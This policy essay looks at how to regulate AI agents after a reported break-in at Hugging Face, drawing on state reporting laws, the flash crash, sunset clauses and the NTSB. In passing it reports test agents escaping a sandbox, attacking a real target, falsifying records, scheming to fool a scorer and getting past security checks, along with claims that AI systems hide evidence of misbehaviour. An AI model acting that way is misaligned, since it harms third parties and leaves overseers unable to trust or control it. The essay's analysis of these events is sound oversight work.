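The bills that followed the Hugging Face break-in have serious gaps, but a flawed rule made after an accident may still be better than a rule made before anything goes wrong, or no rule at all.

Not acting leaves the problem mostly to the courts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program to count the computers connected to the internet. It spread beyond his control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. Morris was the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the weaknesses his program had exposed remained.

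### The case for waiting

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to argue for delaying strict rules until there was better evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but that it was unclear what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. He argues that a law written then could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most important risks.

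He bases this partly on Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that when a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. The 95% looks more like an illustration than a measurement. Changing a law is much harder than rewriting a company's own policy.

Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, so that the evidence could guide stricter rules later. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still wanted stronger measures to wait for better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". By 10 June he was calling for binding regulation, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He wants outside testers to examine the most powerful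 models for four dangers, and the government to be able to block any model that fails. The dangers are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

Amodei changed his mind because of what AI models can do, not because of an accident. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability convinced him that such models threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. A model's abilities can therefore be evidence for a specific rule before the model has harmed anyone. Amodei has a commercial interest in these rules, which could burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic, but his argument about early laws doesn't depend on that interest. He also admits that waiting has a drawback, because he worries that governments are now at least a year behind.

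### The case for acting first

Waiting is a bad strategy if nobody could recover from the first serious accident, but it can make sense when the damage is recoverable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule would cost companies $200 million a year and would halve a 5% chance of a $1 billion accident in the coming year. The rule would prevent an expected $25 million of damage, much less than it costs, so it makes sense to wait a year for better evidence.

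A 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion would add $1 billion to the expected damage. If the rule halves that chance too, it prevents a further $500 million of expected damage, and waiting looks reckless. But if the rule misses the main cause and cuts the chance by only 5%, the extra benefit is $50 million, and waiting looks sensible again. Whether to wait depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how well an early rule would address its causes, and nobody can measure either.

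Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before passing any rule can keep that evidence scarce. Much of it belongs to companies, which choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, because an opponent can use the documents in court. A good safety record can also be falsely reassuring, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it.

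Industries have also asked for more evidence simply to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that every request for evidence is insincere.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with an AI system, such as a ban on releasing it, from rules about how they work, such as duties to assess risks, keep records and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting duties sooner, because they produce the evidence. The paper lists 15 measures of this kind. By its count, the United States had only one of them fully in place in February 2025, a government institute for AI safety.

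Casper and colleagues describe the burden of such measures as generally light. Anthropic's experience suggests some caution, since a company can waste a lot of effort on its own safety procedures. But Amodei supported disclosure laws for much the same reason as Casper and colleagues, so they agree on what to do first.

Bommasani and colleagues add that early choices are hard to reverse and that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely." The internet's designers wrote its protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were already worried about computer security by 1976, when one article described 339 computer crimes with an average loss of $544,000. The protocols stayed in use after the network became commercial, and by then it was too late to secure its foundations. The ways agents communicate and record what they do could become similarly hard to change.

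The internet example also supports Amodei's caution, because an early law can last as long as an early protocol. Bommasani and colleagues accept this, at least for the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers, and they want a way to revise those thresholds.

### Three state laws and one definition

California waited briefly before regulating. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, saying the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked for the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote. A year later the state passed SB 53, a narrower law that drew on the report. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely tracking the other two laws.

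All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and the break-in was an early test of whether legislators had defined that term well. Only California's law was in force then. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, the day before OpenAI's test runs began, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

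The three laws define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) compares the definition with what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed by late July. The table paraphrases the wording in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| What developers must report | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), resulting in death or injury | No: no death or injury |
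| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No: far too little damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No: no death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

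The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and cases where a model evades its developer's control. The break-in arguably involved both, and failed to qualify only because it did too little damage.

The clause on deception applies only if an incident meets all three of its conditions. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to finish the task. In August, an outside investigation found that agents had falsified records and worked for days on ways to fool the scorer, which made deception easier to argue. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the check the agents were trying to fool did not exist. But the agents also got past some real security checks.

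The exception for tests probably does not apply. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would deceive the company or attack a real target. California's exception is better drafted than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which could exclude anything that happens during structured testing.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with little financial damage and no injuries far from mass harm. Ajeya Cotra, who saw the break-in as a major warning, would presumably disagree. A company therefore has to take a position in an unresolved argument before it knows whether it must file a report. Arnold and Llerena object that governments need the reports first, to settle such arguments.

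Even a mandatory report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. OpenAI has voluntarily published far more than that. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed one. Under a broader definition, the state could have received at least a short notice of the more serious incidents alleged in its lawsuit, without an investigation.

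### Why the definition was so narrow

California's legislators had foreseen something very close to the break-in, although Amodei argues for waiting because legislators cannot foresee what will go wrong. A California State Senate press release on an earlier version of SB 53 gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes how late amendments then added the requirement of death or bodily injury to the clauses on model weights and loss of control. Without that requirement, California would have had a much stronger case that OpenAI had to report the attack.

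The sponsors may have had little choice. Before an accident, opponents can call a broad duty excessive, and supporters cannot point to an actual case that a narrower one would miss. Lawmakers who act after an accident have the advantage of such a case. A senator proposing the same amendment today would have to explain why companies should not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

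The history of the definition supports Amodei's fear that early mistakes last. New York and Illinois copied the wording before anyone had tested it. From January 2027, SB 53 requires a yearly review of only the definitions that decide which models and companies it covers. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is more flexible because it lets the responsible office recommend any change in its annual reports, though the first is not due until 2028.

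SB 53 still has advantages over the AI Kill Switch Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the company has released them, so it can cover a research model like the one behind most of the attack. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a developer can drop a safety commitment by publishing a new policy, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits.

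Arnold and Llerena would have companies report any event likely to change what the government knows about risk, including unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but a report could be required without either. Most reports could have longer deadlines, and companies could sometimes combine them and leave out names. This would produce many unimportant reports, but regulators can screen them out, as the American nuclear regulator does with most of the reports it receives.

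### Whether to count on a warning shot

Many people who want stricter AI laws think governments will act only after a warning shot, and some hope for one. Leicht's essay *Against Wake-Up Calls*, which predates the break-in, argues that relying on one is a poor plan. Safeguards may stop amateurs from causing small disasters without stopping a determined group from causing a large one, so a moderate shock may not come first. Near misses seldom make national headlines. If criminals use AI in a cyberattack, investigators may discover its role only after the public has stopped paying attention.

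Leicht also worries that the first shock will concern a lesser problem, such as deepfakes, and that politicians will have taken sides and written laws by the time a more important one arrives. He compares this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its border with Germany, which German forces went around in 1940.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development add that people can misunderstand even a large disaster. Suppose an AI system killed intensive-care patients in several hospitals. The first reports might blame a power cut or a faulty update, and many people would lose interest before investigators found the real cause. On this view, a disaster warns people only if they already know what it would mean and what to do about it, so campaigners have to persuade the public beforehand anyway.

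Events since July suggest that Leicht was too pessimistic about how much attention near misses get. The break-in injured nobody, yet it led to bills, a Senate hearing and lawsuits. He may still be right that near misses don't change policy, since Congress has passed nothing in response. That would fit the evidence that most disasters change little.

His worry about finding the cause too late also remains. The public learned which company's agents were responsible within five days of Hugging Face's disclosure. That happened only because OpenAI traced the attack to its own test and said so, whereas criminals would have had every reason to keep quiet.

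The campaigners were largely right to predict confusion. Journalists repeated the wrong motive for weeks, and experts still disagree about what the attack means. The AI Kill Switch Act also resembles Leicht's Maginot Line, because it was written for a different danger. But it has not passed, so Congress can still change it.

People who hoped for a shock that everyone could recover from got one, and it provided valuable evidence. But they would be unwise to count on another, because the next failure may do far more damage.

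Others think no warning shot is necessary. They argue that most people care but haven't been paying attention, and that concern about AI was already growing quickly in early 2026. Politicians would also have a personal reason to act if they understood that a single AI failure could kill everyone, including them. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had exploded one.

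Nuclear weapons are a weaker example of regulating ahead of accidents than they seem. Governments that understood the danger raced to build the bomb, and early disarmament talks failed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war.

The recent history of AI gives this view better support. Three states passed safety laws without a disaster, and Amodei called for binding rules a month before the break-in. Concern has also spread beyond AI specialists. On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). But the groups sued after the break-in, which may have encouraged them, and the three state laws mostly require companies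 to disclose information. It is much less clear that a state could pass the kind of rule Amodei now wants, one that could block a model's release, before an accident has made the danger obvious.

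## Ways to correct a rule made in haste

California could still widen its definition of an AI incident, and Congress could rewrite the AI Kill Switch Act before passing it. American stock market regulators had the data and the power to correct the rules they made after the "flash crash" of 2010.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down more than 4% for the day, dropped another 5 or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Computers were doing much of the trading. As buyers withdrew, automated orders went through at whatever prices remained, and shares in some large companies sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from those of moments earlier.

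An early theory was that a trader had typed "billion" instead of "million". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, acted before the real cause was known. On 10 June it approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The rule was a pilot due to end in December, and it initially covered only the companies in the S&P 500 index.

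The SEC and the futures market regulator published their findings on 30 September. They traced the crash to an investment fund selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures through a program that adjusted its sales to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed many of these contracts back and forth. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures exchange objected that the fund had done more than half of its selling while prices were recovering.

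In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders you intend to cancel. On the day of the crash his sell orders were worth up to $200 million and made up at least a fifth of the sell orders in that futures market. The 2010 diagnosis had not mentioned spoofing. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the crash from order data and thought it highly unlikely that he had caused it. They put more weight on the fund's sale and the unsettled market that day.

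The trading pauses made sense under any of these explanations. During the crash, the futures exchange's safeguard had stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. This is only one case, but it suggests that a short pause can help whatever started the fall.

The first design was flawed because a pause began only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy share. This happened to the Washington Post Company within a week of the rule taking effect. In 2013 exchanges began replacing the rule with "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. For most large shares the band is 5% either way, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

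The new design failed in a different way on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. These funds hold many shares, and their prices normally stay close to the value of those shares because traders buy whichever is cheaper. With so many pauses, traders could not tell what the funds were worth or be sure of selling what they bought. One large S&P 500 fund briefly fell about 26%, while the index fell only about 5%. Some securities reopened with bands around a distorted price and immediately paused again. Over the next two years, the exchanges and the SEC changed how the bands are set at the opening and made other venues wait until a share's main exchange had reopened it. The SEC made the system permanent in 2019.

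The correction took nine years, but each fault was visible within days because exchanges record every trade. No such record exists for AI agents. A similar rule for agents could automatically suspend a test when, for example, an agent in a sandbox reaches the internet. The rule would also need to specify who may restart the test and on what evidence, since restarting was the weak point in 2015 and at OpenAI in July.

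### Sunset clauses

The trading pauses began as a pilot, so the SEC had to decide repeatedly whether to extend them. A sunset clause forces a similar decision, because the law ends on a set date unless legislators renew it. Romano wants one in every major financial law passed in a crisis. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation*, she would also have independent experts review the law against criteria chosen in advance and report their findings on a fixed schedule. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she adds a streamlined vote so that Congress cannot simply ignore the experts.

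John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, objects that financial companies would exploit the process and that agencies will fix a law's flaws over time anyway. His concern about industry is reasonable, because a company that lost the argument just after a crisis would get another chance once the public had stopped paying attention. Romano replies that financial companies often disagree with one another, and that unions and public pension funds lobby too. She also thinks lobbying over the detailed rules would be less intense if everybody knew Congress would review them again.

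Her reply is weaker when applied to AI agents. A few developers have most of the money and nearly all the technical evidence, and no group with the standing of the pension funds regularly opposes them. An expert panel would help only if it could get evidence from outside the companies.

Legislators may also renew a law without examining it. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended another, which let the government obtain business records. Most of the public did not know at the time that the National Security Agency was using this power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans.

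Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the government's bulk collection of phone records in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. When the legal authority for it next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date helped because opponents only had to block a renewal, not pass a repeal. But earlier expiry dates had achieved little while the important facts were secret.

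A useful law can also lapse by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks had broad support, yet it expired on 30 September 2025 when Congress failed to agree on a spending bill. Congress revived it about six weeks later.

Romano gives other reasons why sunset clauses are rare. Companies dislike not knowing which rules will apply, though she thinks several years is long enough for financial firms to plan. Legislators do not want to hand control to a future Congress, and some think an expiry date implies that their work is faulty.

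A law on AI agents could put an expiry date only on its most burdensome parts, such as a power to order shutdowns. Reporting duties should last longer, because the review before expiry would need the data they produce. A short automatic extension would keep the law from lapsing because of an unrelated dispute. Three years might be a sensible period, since a law written for the agents of 2026 may fit those of 2029 badly, but nobody has tested how long such a law stays useful.

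### Letting an agency revise the rule

Congress can also give an agency the power to write and change the details. The agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final version with its reasons, which a court can review. It can correct a definition by repeating these steps, without a new act of Congress. The law has to grant this power clearly, because since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress may still tell an agency to define a term.

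The Dodd-Frank Act shows how such a definition can change under pressure. The act required firms that bundle mortgages into securities to keep 5% of the risk, except for safer "qualified" mortgages, which it left regulators to define. In 2011 they proposed requiring a 20% down payment. As Romano recounts, legislators, the housing industry, consumer groups and community activists all lobbied against this, and the final definition in 2014 required no down payment.

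This looks like capture, where an agency comes to serve those it regulates, but people outside the industry also wanted the change. Romano also cites research suggesting that the 5% requirement was a mistake, because banks that had kept mortgage risk were among those that got into trouble in 2008. If so, the looser definition may have done some good.

Delay may be the more common problem. Four years after Dodd-Frank passed, agencies had missed 45% of its 280 rulemaking deadlines and had yet to propose nearly a quarter of the rules it required. Romano blames lobbying as well as the number and complexity of the rules.

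Congress dealt with delay more successfully in a 1984 law on hazardous waste. The law banned burying untreated waste after certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. This gave industry a reason to want the standards finished, and the agency, which had missed many earlier deadlines, met the main ones.

An AI law could similarly start with a broad definition that covers any agent that gets out of a test environment, whether or not anyone is hurt, and let an agency narrow it after seeing the first reports. Developers who wanted a lighter duty would then have to give the agency evidence for it. The state laws instead start with narrow definitions, so a company that benefits from the gaps has no reason to help close them.

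### Separating causes from blame

A legislature or an agency can only correct a rule well if somebody has established what happened. The NTSB does this for American transport. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly because it often has to criticise the department.

The NTSB does not decide who is legally at fault. Its investigations have no opposing sides, and the law bars people who sue for damages from using its conclusions as evidence, though courts can admit the facts its investigators gather. Companies and their staff therefore have less reason to keep quiet, but regulators, prosecutors and victims can still bring cases against them.

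Manufacturers and airlines take part in the factual stage, since the company that built an aircraft knows it best. But they may also be at fault. After a Boeing 747 exploded near New York in 1996, Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies of whether fuel vapour in the central tank could ignite. Investigators later learned that Boeing had withheld a relevant study of the military version.

Regulators can take urgent measures before a full investigation is finished. Within six weeks of the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, the NTSB had called for a ban on some helicopter flights there (The Journal, *NTSB urges ban on some helicopter flights at Washington airport*), and the FAA had already restricted them. The final report came about a year after the crash, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation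 Safety Board* (2026).

The NTSB also used its findings to check the ALERT Act, a House bill written in response to the collision. In February 2026 it published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its own recommendations, and concluded that the bill fell short. By late March the sponsors had revised the text with the NTSB's help. Nobody in government has published a comparable check of the AI Kill Switch Act. Such a check could have revealed the Act's gaps concerning tests and unreleased models.

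But a regulator can reject the NTSB's advice. In September the NTSB rated the FAA's answers to 11 of 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not agreed to require a system that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The NTSB calculated that this system could have warned the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. Congress had not settled the matter either, and in late July was still in a months-long standoff over rival bills (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

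### An investigator for AI agents

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a similar body for AI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length from their proposal, which appeared in the Guardian in September. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To limit the burden, investigations would begin only after clearly defined triggers and cover only the incident itself. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take the lead so that a company did not face several investigations at once.

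Subpoena power would fix the most obvious weakness of the July inquiry, which was that OpenAI had set its scope. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for that inquiry, but a letter from one senator cannot force a company to answer.

*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, under which investigators could also impose remedies. A government agency would have access to the inside of an AI system to find the root causes of an incident, and could then order every relevant developer to improve its security. The proposal covers only the most extreme threats to national security.

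Letting one agency both investigate incidents and issue rules would avoid the NTSB's problem of unanswered advice. But developers' staff would probably speak less freely to an agency that could impose costly orders, and an order based on a wrong diagnosis would immediately bind the whole industry. If such an agency had acted on the first account of the Hugging Face break-in, it might have ordered every developer to hide test answers better. While experts still disagree about the causes of agent incidents, it seems safer to keep the two jobs separate and require the regulator to answer each recommendation publicly by a deadline. The Department of Transportation must already do this within 90 days for NTSB recommendations.

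On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a framework that sets out what such a body would need to learn. According to The Decoder's summary, an investigation should establish which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. It should also test whether the company's planned fixes address those causes.

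METR says outsiders investigating an incident need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower first inquiry to give the public the basic facts sooner.

Airlines have to preserve wreckage and records after a crash, and a law on AI incidents would need an equivalent requirement. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the businesses that use agents keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and hand them to investigators on request. For the most serious incidents, developers should also have to keep the model in a form investigators can run.

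Crash investigators can usually read all the important records themselves, but the July investigators had to rely on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They warned that this dependence could weaken their work, according to *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026). An official body would face the same problem. It could compare analyses of the same transcripts by several companies' models, though models trained in similar ways may make similar mistakes.

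Cost is not a strong objection. The NTSB spends roughly $140 million a year across all forms of transport. According to METR's *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. It may be harder to hire people who understand frontier models and do not expect to work for the companies that build them.

### Confidential reports of near misses

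Investigators can also look at events in which nobody was hurt. In late 2023 the NTSB had six open investigations into aircraft or vehicles that were wrongly on a runway, according to testimony from its chair, Homendy (2023). But it can only investigate near misses it hears about.

Aviation's main scheme for collecting reports of near misses followed an accident. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

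The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, took it over the next year as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names before anyone else sees a report. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident. The scheme now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

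These reports are useful for finding hazards but poor for measuring risk, because people choose whether to report. Even official incident counts can mislead. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large American airlines in the 1990s and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. With so few airlines and fatal crashes, chance could explain the result, but it doesn't support ranking airlines by their incident counts.

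Reports can be more useful for identifying a particular danger. Before the 2025 collision in Washington, the FAA had data on 15,214 occasions in about three years when aircraft came too close to one another near the airport. PBS reported that from 2011 to 2024, an airliner there received an automatic warning to avoid a helicopter at least once a month. These figures look damning in hindsight, and a fair test would also count other busy places that had many close calls but no collision. Even so, the collision was the kind of accident that had prompted those warnings, and the FAA changed the helicopter routes only afterwards.

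Employees of AI companies also know about incidents that outsiders do not. Senator Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI staff member who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". A confidential reporting scheme would let such a person describe the message boards of May and June to a body that could warn other developers. As in the aviation model, the body should have no power to punish, and the law should protect the person who reports an incident but not excuse the company.

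The scheme would also have to settle whether people can report anonymously and what happens after a report arrives, two of the seven design choices that Wei and Heim (2026) list in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They count events that could have caused harm as incidents, as aviation does. A frontier developer has far fewer employees than the airlines have pilots, so removing a name may not hide who wrote a detailed report. The body might have to combine several reports or wait before publishing them, which would delay the warning.

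Voluntary reports would also miss anything staff had not noticed, so they would work best alongside a legal duty on companies to report escapes from test environments. Automatic logs could capture some of what people miss, as flight recorders do, but an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might alter its logs. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as closely as their most important security systems.
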